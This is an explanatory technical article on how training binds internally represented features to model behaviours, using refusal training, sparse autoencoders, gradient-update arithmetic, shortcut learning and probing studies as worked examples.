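# How training shapes which features become tied to particular model behaviours

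## Features, behaviours and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word or word-piece is. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical weights instead of programming its abilities line by line, so researchers then have to work out what the resulting network computes. Part of that work is studying how what a model represents is linked to what it does. A model can represent information about a text that never affects its answer, and further training can change whether the answer depends on that information.

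Books and web pages discuss burglary, poisoning and fraud at length, so a model trained only to predict such text may already distinguish a request for help with a burglary from a request for help with a lost key. It may still continue both with instructions, because it has not yet been trained to decline anything. Refusal training comes later, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way of getting models to decline inappropriate or unsupported requests selectively. After this training, the model apologises and declines to help with the burglary. Its response depends on an internal sign that the request is harmful and on a connection from that sign to refusing. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) also distinguishes recognising harm from carrying out a refusal, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*,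 treat the two as separate directions inside chat models.

A *feature* is a property that a model represents internally, here the harmfulness of the request. A *behaviour* is a measurable pattern in a model's outputs on a stated set of prompts. The *readout* is how strongly, and in which direction, the later layers of the network make a feature move the output. A *binding* is the causal connection through which an active feature changes a particular behaviour. The model in the example had the feature before refusal training and acquired the binding through it.

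Which behaviour is being measured depends on the stated set of prompts. Zhao and colleagues measure refusal as the share of prompts whose responses contain a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A model can score high on a list of burglary requests and also refuse the harmless request to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room. Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones are different behaviours, and a feature may drive one without driving the other.

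A feature is bound to a behaviour if it helps cause that behaviour. A feature can be active every time a model refuses and still contribute nothing to the refusal. For example, if most harmful prompts happened to be questions, the feature "this is a question" might be active during many refusals without helping to cause them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that activation alone does not establish a causal contribution. Establishing one requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes.

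The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any. The essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* observes that people usually mean a property of the input that the model represents and that one can manipulate to change the model's behaviour in a sensible way. That usage makes the binding to behaviour part of the definition, so it excludes a feature that affects nothing yet. The burglary example requires such a feature, so the feature and its binding need separate words.

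### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits a prompt into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the model's *activations*. A layer adds its results to the list it receives and does not overwrite it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. In simplified notation, the update that Zhao and colleagues give for layer l and token position t is

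h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention(l, t) + MLP(l, t)

where h is the list of numbers. The attention term brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms what has accumulated at that position. Attention runs in one direction only: a position can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones. The model generates its answer from the last position. As Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains, information about a text in the prompt can therefore reach the answer only through the positions that follow the text. Readout covers this transport as well as the final choice of a word.

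A list of numbers is also an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. In what Elhage and colleagues call a linear representation, each feature has its own direction in that space, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that activations have only two entries. Let harmfulness have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "this is a question" the direction (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to it. A harmful question in which harmfulness is active at strength 2 and question form at strength 1 has the activation

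2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2)

The harmfulness of the request depends on both entries of the activation. One calculates it by multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the harmfulness direction and adding the products: 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.

Now suppose the later layers compute a refusal score from this activation by weighting its entries with (0.6, −0.8), and that the model refuses when the score is positive. The score is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the model complies. Harmfulness doesn't affect the score, because its direction gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 under these weights. If training changes the weights to (1.8, 0.1), each unit of harmfulness adds 1.5 to the score. The same activation now scores 2, and the model refuses. Training has changed the readout without changing how the model represents the request.

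In a real network, the effect of one unit of a feature varies from prompt to prompt and can change sign, because the later layers do not compute a single weighted sum. A figure such as 1.5 would be an average over some set of prompts.

A vector with two entries has room for only two perpendicular directions. A third feature, say "the text is in German", would have to point partly along the others, so German text would register as slightly harmful or slightly question-like. Elhage and colleagues call the packing of more features than dimensions *superposition*. They argue that a network can tolerate the interference if most features are inactive most of the time, and spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. Superposition means that researchers cannot read features off the individual entries.

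A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the most common tool for getting them back. It is a small network with two parts, which researchers train on activations they have collected from the model. The encoder converts an activation x into a long list of strengths z, one for each entry in a learned dictionary of directions. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. In the version that Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, use, the two steps are

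z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, the W and b terms are weights that the SAE learns, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training shrinks the gap between x and x̂. Since only a few dictionary entries may be active at once, the SAE has to find directions that each account for a good deal of some activations, and the hope is that these match the model's own features. Researchers then usually label an entry by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly.

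An SAE feature is a hypothesis about what the model represents. The rebuilt activation is never exact, and the part it misses may matter to the model. The features an SAE finds also depend on the dictionary's size and on the text that supplied the activations. Sparsity can produce odd divisions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an entry that fires on words beginning with "e" except "elephant", which has its own entry. More than one dictionary may also be faithful to the same model. The essay on generic "features" describes an imaginary network that sorts red and blue eggs and cubes. One can describe it with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each kind of object, and an SAE might favour the four because fewer of them are active at a time. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish what causes a component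 to activate from the downstream effects of its activation. A label based on strongly activating passages describes only the cause, so an entry labelled "harmful request" may not be tied to refusal at all.

### The stages of training and what a checkpoint preserves

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each next token in passages from a large corpus, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a *base model*, which continues text and has not been separately trained as an assistant.

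*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text now consists of example responses to imitate, typically the assistant's side of a dialogue. To teach refusal, the examples pair harmful requests with polite refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using the model at the start of this stage as the reference. DPO learns directly from the pairs, whereas earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict which response people prefer.

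In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model generates responses and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward may come from human preferences, usually through a model that predicts them (RL from human feedback, or RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct (RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR).

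Everything after pretraining is called *post-training*. Developers combine the stages differently and may leave some out. According to the influential "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Laubrock traces to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, a model learns what it knows during pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and style of response. If this is right, post-training should work mostly on existing features.

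A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training. Researchers can run it on any prompt, record its activations, fit an SAE to them and intervene on its features. Comparing checkpoints from the end of each stage lets researchers tell whether a change happened during SFT or DPO, for example.

A model's saved weights do not record the order of the training examples or the individual updates between saves. If one unit of harmfulness adds nothing to the refusal score at step 1,000 and adds 1.5 at step 2,000, the effect may have grown steadily, jumped within ten steps, or risen to 3 and fallen back. The two saved files are the same in each case, and neither records which examples caused the change. Developers can publish the data order separately. The open Pythia models come with training data in a fixed, already shuffled order. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) reuse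 that order in *Learning to Read Out* to train their own small models on the same sequence of text.

### Three ways training can change a binding

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compare a base model with its fine-tuned version using a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for several models or checkpoints at once. In what they present as a preliminary note, they suggest that fine-tuning may add features the base model lacked, use existing features in new contexts, or use an existing concept in a new way. All three can lead to the same result for a binding, and the two-entry example can illustrate them numerically. A feature's contribution to the refusal score is its activation on the prompt times its effect per unit of activation.

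| What training changes | Activation of harmfulness on the prompt | Effect per unit on the refusal score | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It creates the feature | no such feature → 2 | none → 1.5 | 0 → 3 |
| It changes when the feature fires | 0 → 2 | 1.5 → 1.5 | 0 → 3 |
| It changes the readout | 2 → 2 | 0 → 1.5 | 0 → 3 |

When training creates a feature, the model begins to represent a distinction it did not represent before, and the later layers must also respond to it. Proving that training created a feature is hard, since a feature that seems new may have been present earlier but too weak for the SAE to find.

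A change in firing widens or narrows the range of prompts that activate a feature, without changing the feature or its effect. The harmfulness feature might at first respond only to crude requests and later also to the same requests in polite language. Comparing feature directions before and after training would miss this. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) raises this difficulty for small models that learn from a larger one. Du and colleagues therefore look at activations. They average a feature's activation over a set of examples at each checkpoint and subtract the starting value from the final one. That difference measures only firing, so it would miss a feature whose effect doubles while it fires as often as before.

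When the readout changes, the model represents the request as before, but later layers use the information differently. Training can also reverse a feature's effect, so that a feature that once pushed towards refusal now pushes away from it. Each of the three changes can happen in reverse too, so a binding can weaken because a feature disappears, fires less often or loses its effect.

The changes can occur together, and then the credit does not divide cleanly. Write x for the activation and g for the effect per unit. If x rises from 1 to 2 while g rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the contribution goes from 0.5 to 3. The higher activation would have added 0.5 by itself and the stronger effect 1; the remaining 1 exists only because both changed. He and colleagues write out this split for the last step of the network, where a matrix of weights, the *unembedding*, converts the final activation h into a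 score for each possible next token:

Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

Here w is the token's row of the matrix, and Δ is the change between two checkpoints. They use "readout" only for this matrix, which is narrower than the sense defined above, but the difficulty they describe applies to both senses: the scores alone are not enough to separate a change in the activation from a change in the weights that convert it.

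Full access to a finished model's internals would not be enough to recover its history either. Every row of the table ends with an activation of 2 and an effect of 1.5, so three models with different histories could have identical weights at the end. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, make a similar case for following features from their first appearance, because a feature that formed early and persisted can look the same in the final snapshot as one that arrived late. They record both what a feature responds to and the direction in which it influences predictions, because the two need not stabilise at the same time.

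To explain a binding between a feature and a behaviour, researchers must answer three questions: how training forms it, what evidence would reveal it in a given model, and when in training it appeared. They can detect a binding by intervening on a finished model. To learn how or when it formed, they also need checkpoints from during training, the training data, or new training runs on data they control.

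## How gradient updates strengthen one feature's effect over another's

Training aims to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the target outputs in the training data. *Gradient descent* calculates how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure doesn't take into account which feature the developer had in mind, so it can strengthen the effect of a different feature on the model's behaviour. In the simplest case, we can calculate how much a feature's effect grows.

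### The update for a linear readout

Suppose the later layers compute a single weighted sum, as in the refusal score of the previous section, and suppose the features themselves stay fixed. Let x_i be the activation of feature i and w_i its effect per unit, so that the score is s = Σ w_i x_i. If the target is y and the loss is ½(s − y)², raising w_i slightly raises s by x_i times as much. The gradient-descent step is therefore

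Δw_i = η (y − s) x_i

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Each weight changes in proportion to the error times the feature's activation. A feature that is silent on an example gains nothing from it, and an example that the model already gets right changes no weights at all. If two features are active on an example with an error, both gain, even if only one of them has anything to do with why the target is what it is.

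A feature's activation scales both the weight it gains in a gradient update and the effect of that weight on the score. A feature active at 3 gains three times as much weight as a feature active at 1, and the model multiplies that gain by 3 instead of 1 when it computes the score. The more active feature therefore accounts for nine times as much of the change in the score.

SFT follows the same rule with a different error. The model converts its scores into a probability p_v for each possible next token v, and the usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token. The effect of feature i on the score of token v changes by

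Δw_{v,i} = η (t_v − p_v) x_i

where t_v is 1 for the actual token and 0 for every other. Suppose the example response to a burglary request begins with "Sorry", and the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.01 and "Sure" 0.6. For each unit of activation, every active feature gains 0.99η towards "Sorry" and loses 0.6η towards "Sure". Once the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.95, the same example adds only 0.05η. Every token of the response contributes a term of this kind. The formula is exact for perpendicular feature directions. Under superposition, an active feature also changes the effect of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

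### Preference pairs and sampled responses

DPO replaces the target with an ordering of two responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define an implicit reward r̂ for each response: β times the logarithm of how much more probable the model now makes the response than the reference model does, where β controls how far training may move from the reference. They show that the update follows

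β σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

Here π is the model's probability for a response, ∇ the gradient with respect to the weights, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To turn this into a rule for features, give each whole response one score, Σ w_i x_i, and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient of log π for a response is then its activation minus the average activation over all possible responses. That average is the same for both members of a pair and cancels, which leaves

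Δw_i = η β σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen) × (x_i(chosen) − x_i(rejected))

Each update strengthens a feature's effect in proportion to how much more active the feature is in the chosen response than in the rejected one. If the chosen responses are both more accurate and longer, training also strengthens the effect of length. The σ term, which weights each update, is 0.5 at the start, when the model and the reference agree, and falls to about 0.12 once the chosen response leads by 2 in implicit reward. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that dropping this weighting could make the model degenerate.

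The token-level rule explains how DPO can tie a prompt's harmfulness to refusal, which seems impossible under the response-level rule because both responses answer the same prompt. Where the responses first differ, the chosen one continues with "Sorry" and the rejected one with "Sure", but the activations that predict these two tokens are identical. The update therefore increases harmfulness's effect on "Sorry" and decreases its effect on "Sure" by the same amount.

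How quickly gradient updates strengthen one feature's effect over another's depends on the data. A theoretical analysis, *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), relates the rate of DPO's weight updates to how distinguishable the preferred and dispreferred responses are. In a mixed dataset, DPO may therefore learn some behaviours before others for reasons unrelated to their importance.

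In reinforcement learning, the weight on each sampled response is its *advantage* A, roughly its reward minus the reward one would have expected. With the same response-level score, and advantages that average zero,

Δw_i = η × average of A(y) x_i(y) over the sampled responses y

For example, a model might give four answers to a mathematics problem, two correct with an advantage of +½ each and two wrong with an advantage of −½ each. If a feature is active at strength 1 in only the two correct answers, its effect grows by (½ + ½)/4 = 0.25 times the learning rate η. If both correct answers and one wrong one have a confident tone, the tone's effect grows by 0.125η even though it didn't help. If all four answers were confident, the tone's effect wouldn't grow.

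The advantage is usually an estimate. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that in PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, developers train a reward model and a value model to estimate it. Errors in either model affect how much credit features receive. DPO avoids those errors because developers can compute its gradient exactly, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Sampling also limits what RL can strengthen, because a feature that never appears in the model's own responses has zero activation in every term of the average.

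### Two features competing for the same target

In this example with invented numbers, a developer trains a refusal score on prompts, 90% of which are harmful. On the harmful prompts, the intended feature (harmfulness) has an activation of 1, the unintended feature ("this is a request") has an activation of 3, and the target score is 1. The other 10% are harmless requests, where only the unintended feature is active, again at 3, and the target is 0. The score is a linear readout of the two features, the loss is squared error, and both weights start at zero.

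Averaging the update rule over all the prompts gives Δw = η(b − Hw), where

H = [0.9, 2.7; 2.7, 9]  and  b = (0.9, 2.7)

The entries of H are the averages of x_i x_j, and the entries of b are the averages of y x_i. H is also the *curvature matrix* of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss bends in each direction. Training stops changing the weights when Hw = b, and the only solution is w = (1, 0), which gives harmfulness all the effect and the request feature none.

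The weights approach their final values at two different rates, set by the eigenvalues of H. These solve λ² − 9.9λ + 0.81 = 0 and are about 9.82 and 0.083. Each belongs to a *mode*, a combination of the two weights that training adjusts independently of the other combination. Every step multiplies the remaining error in a mode by 1 − ηλ, so for small steps the mode with the smaller eigenvalue converges about 119 times more slowly. The fast mode points along (0.290, 0.957), which raises both weights, but mainly the request feature's. The slow mode points along (0.957, −0.290), which raises the weight on harmfulness and lowers the request feature's.

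The fast mode's share of the final solution is 0.290 × (0.290, 0.957), or about (0.08, 0.28). If the slow mode has not yet moved, a harmful request scores 0.92, close to its target. A harmless one scores 3 × 0.277 = 0.83, where it should score 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, training reaches nearly this point within two steps:

| Step | Weight on harmfulness | Weight on "request" | Score, harmful request (target 1) | Score, harmless request (target 0) |
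|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.004 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Testing the checkpoints at steps 2 and 500 on harmful requests alone would show a small improvement, from 0.92 to 1.00, but ablation would show that they rely mainly on different features. At step 2, removing the request feature lowers the score of a harmful request from 0.92 to 0.10, while removing the harmfulness feature lowers it only to 0.82. At step 500, removing the request feature changes almost nothing, while removing the harmfulness feature lowers the score to 0.01. Comparing activations would not reveal this difference, because only the readout has changed. The loss is not much help either, because convergence of the fast mode alone lowers the mean squared error from 0.9 to about 0.08.

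The request feature is active on every prompt, so it doesn't help distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. It gains weight because most targets are 1 and its activation is large. If its activation were 1 instead of 3, the fast mode would take the weights to about (0.47, 0.50), and a harmless request would score 0.50 at that stage. Removing the harmless prompts would matter even more, because training would stop at (0.1, 0.3), where the weights fit every harmful prompt perfectly. A harmless request would then score 0.9 however long training continued.

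### Gradient starvation

With cross-entropy, a strong feature can also slow the learning of a weaker one by reducing the error that drives both features' updates. Suppose a two-way classifier gives an example a score of 0, so the correct class has a probability of 0.5 and the error is 0.5. If a quickly learned feature raises the score to 3, the error falls to 0.05. Every other feature active on that example now receives about a tenth of the update it would have received at the start. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for a case of this, in which the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

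*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) formally defines feature i as starving feature j if making i stronger in the data reduces the trained network's response to j. The paper proves that this happens when two features differ in strength and the training examples make learning one affect learning the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. The features are mathematical directions of that linearised network and need not match anything a person would name.

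One demonstration used points in a plane and a small network with 500 hidden units. Shifting the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, made the network rely on the horizontal position and ignore the vertical. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical position.

They then trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, and tested them on images in which it agreed 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test. *Spectral decoupling*, which penalises large output scores so that no feature alone can drive the error to zero, raised test accuracy to 68.4%. A network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. When they blanked out the digits and left only the misleading colours, the ordinary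 and decoupled networks both scored 9.4%, so both still used colour. Spectral decoupling had made the colour-based predictions less confident, which allowed the digit's shape to outweigh colour.

The CelebA task was to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.35% to 83.24% but lowered average accuracy from 94.61% to 91.64%. These gains are evidence that the starved features were learnable from the same data. They are weaker evidence that spectral decoupling would work in practice, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned its settings on the digit task with access to the test conditions and tuned four separate settings for CelebA.

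### Predictive features and available features

The request feature in the worked example won early because it was large. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this kind of advantage *availability*, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from the input, and distinguish it from *predictivity*, meaning how reliably the feature indicates the label.

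Each classification task had two hidden features, a core feature that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often than that. Scaling up the shortcut could make it more available, and passing a feature through layers of a random network, which the classifier would have to undo, could make it less available. The experiments trained each model on 3,200 examples and compared its reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. A bias of 0 means the model and the optimal classifier rely on the shortcut equally, and the maximum bias is 1.

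When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in scale was large enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one such case. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had hardly any bias, but adding a single layer of non-linear units produced one. The worked example fits this pattern, because its linear readout prefers the larger feature only temporarily and ends with the correct weights. In a non-linear network, the preference can last until the end of training. Hermann and colleagues also derived this difference mathematically, using approximations that hold for very wide two-layer networks.

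They found the same effect in photographs. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, to tell water birds from land birds. The bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the network relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. Shrinking the background, covering patches of it or removing its colour made the network classify by the bird more often, even though the labels stayed the same. This is fairly direct evidence that availability affects which feature the network uses, at least in vision.

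### Features that the model has but barely uses

A network can also compute two features equally well but represent one much more strongly than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reached perfect accuracy on both, yet the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the activations just before the output. Its share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, especially while they were learning the hard property.

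Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, so learning order explains only part of the bias. Another part arises because a network can compute a complex property in several ways, each of which leaves a different pattern in the activations. *Representation biases* (2025), which revisits these experiments, reaches the same conclusion. Frequency also matters, since properties present in 10% of the examples took up less of the activations than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

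Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Properties that the model had to output earlier also took up more of its activations. There were exceptions, such as one family of image networks that represented shape most strongly even though it learned shape last.

A feature's strength in the activations is a poor measure of how strongly it is tied to a behaviour. When Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted each property's direction in one of these networks, they could flip either answer without changing the other, and the hard property needed much smaller interventions. Its activation varied less, but each unit of change had more effect on the answer. An SAE, or any other method that picks out the largest patterns in the activations, could therefore miss a feature on which a behaviour depends.

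Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found useful features in networks that appeared to ignore them. They trained a classifier normally, froze everything except the final layer, and fitted a new one on a small balanced dataset in which the misleading feature no longer predicted the label. The new final layer could use only features that were already present in the frozen layers.

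| Task | Misleading feature | Worst-group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (relation between two sentences) | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic or neutral comment) | mention of a group such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The two text tasks used BERT, an early language model. The gain was smallest on MultiNLI, where a method that trains the whole network with knowledge of the groups did better, at 77.7%. Average accuracy fell in all four tasks. On Waterbirds it fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on most photographs.

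Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on bird photographs in which the background always matched the bird. On test photographs with mismatched backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%, compared with 94% for the same birds against plain grey. Pretraining on a large image collection may have supplied the bird features, so they also trained networks from scratch on pairs of small images, one easy to classify and one hard. When the easy image predicted the label perfectly, the networks misclassified every mismatched pair in the worst group. A new final layer could still classify the hard image with high accuracy if it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. Networks therefore often learn features that they don't use, but not always.

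This method replaces the final layer and measures how well the new one performs. It provides strong evidence that the frozen layers carry the useful information and that the original final layer gave it too little weight. It does not show how the network would have behaved with a few more examples during its original training.

### Where the linear account fails

In real training, features change along with the weights. If earlier layers are free to change a feature's activation, the same calculation used for the weights gives the activation update Δx_i = η(y − s)w_i. A feature that already has a large effect on the score therefore also receives the strongest push to become more active. For small steps, its contribution w_i x_i changes by about η(y − s)(x_i² + w_i²). The contribution of a feature with activation 2 and effect 0.5 would grow about 16 times as much as that of a feature with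 activation 0.5 and effect 0.1. Early advantages can therefore compound, which the fixed-feature example does not show.

The rule also implies that features should change less when the readout is already good, because the error is then small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) examines this by training only the final layer for different lengths of time before training the whole network. Feature vectors that adapted mildly stretched slightly but kept their direction, while those that adapted strongly, as when the first stage was skipped, rotated until they no longer lined up with the original vectors.

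Features in language models may often change relatively little during SFT. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which labels features with a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, reports that activations before and after fine-tuning remain highly aligned even after substantial training. This supports treating features as roughly fixed, but an influential feature can occupy so little of the total activation that it could change without noticeably reducing the alignment. The same study also identifies individual SAE features that fine-tuning disrupted.

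Large models are usually trained with *Adam*, the standard optimiser, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Rich and the Simple* that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of each gradient. In the worked example, plain gradient descent raises the two weights in a ratio of 1 to 3 at the first step, while Adam raises them equally. If training continues with very small steps based only on signs, the request feature's weight peaks at about 0.23, and the score for a harmless request peaks at 0.69, compared with 0.83 under plain gradient descent. The weight on harmfulness then climbs steadily to 1 without the long delay.

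Vasudeva and colleagues proved a related result for two-layer networks on artificial data. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary from one feature, while a simplified Adam without momentum learned a bent boundary that used both. They also report that Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent on six datasets with misleading features, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. But Adam did not correct the neglect of the second feature in Pezeshki and colleagues' demonstration, and Lampinen and colleagues found large gaps between easy and hard features with every optimiser they tried, unless they also switched off random units during training. Adam also rescales individual weights, whereas a feature in a language model is usually a direction spread over many weights, so the correction in the two-weight example may not carry over.

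The last layer of a deep network can only reweight the features it receives from earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an image classifier rely on shape instead of texture. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Much of the preference for shape must have come from earlier layers, which the linear account leaves out.

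### Tests in language models

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies the same ideas to language models, arguing that transformers learn grammatical patterns before meaning because the loss curves more steeply along the syntactic directions. As in the worked example, if errors of similar size remain in both sets of directions, the more steeply curved set dominates the update. The argument relies on an approximation near a solution and on the two sets having different curvatures, which the paper reports checking empirically. This explanation concerns the speed of learning and does not by itself identify which feature drives a particular output.

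Changing the data tests this more directly. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) trains a small model briefly, uses its losses to find examples without an easily learned feature, and repeats or rephrases those examples in the main training set. A model trained on the altered set learned features at a more even pace and reached a lower validation loss. Similarly, in the worked example, raising the share of harmless requests from 10% to 50% cuts the ratio between the modes' speeds from 119 to 38, and lowers the harmless score after the fast mode from 0.83 to 0.50.

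It is less clear whether simplicity is the cause. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that language models first learn how often individual words occur and which words follow each other, and cautions that the bias might be towards frequent patterns, which also tend to be simple. The update rule would produce either bias, since a feature that is active more often receives more updates. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different criterion, predicting that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once it has enough data for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. Its predictions matched the order in which networks switched features on a partly artificial benchmark.

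The effect of fine-tuning depends as much on what a model already represents as on the new examples. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues could predict a feature's influence on a model's decisions from how easily they could extract it after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) examines whether the same holds for RL. Extractability alone does not determine which feature a model prefers, however. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on sentences that a grammatical rule and a superficial cue classified equally well. Models learned to represent the grammatical features early in pretraining, but needed far more text to prefer them to the superficial cue.

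## What evidence shows that a feature drives a behaviour

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a feature drives a behaviour, and each supports a different claim. If a simple classifier can recover the feature from a model's activations, the model carries that information. If the feature is more active when the behaviour occurs, the two are correlated. If removing the feature weakens the behaviour, the feature was necessary for it on those prompts. If adding the feature produces the behaviour, the feature was sufficient for it. Only the last two tests are interventions, so only they can establish that the feature drives the behaviour.

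### What a probe can decode

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations. High accuracy may mean that the model represents the property, but a probe can also learn the task itself. For example, if the activations identify each word, a flexible probe can memorise which words are usually nouns.

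*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much of a probe's success could come from memorising. The probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, a *control task* gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

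Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike language because they always give a word like "love" the same tag, even though it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored as the least selective, although other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. Low selectivity is best read as inconclusive because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, it leaves open whether the probe exploited something irrelevant.

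The control also has to hold constant any other cue the probe could use to score well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To account for this, one control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis, across Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored higher than this control.

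### What the model uses

Even a selective probe cannot show whether the model uses what the probe decodes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the activations just before BERT predicts a word. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

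| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | As many random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
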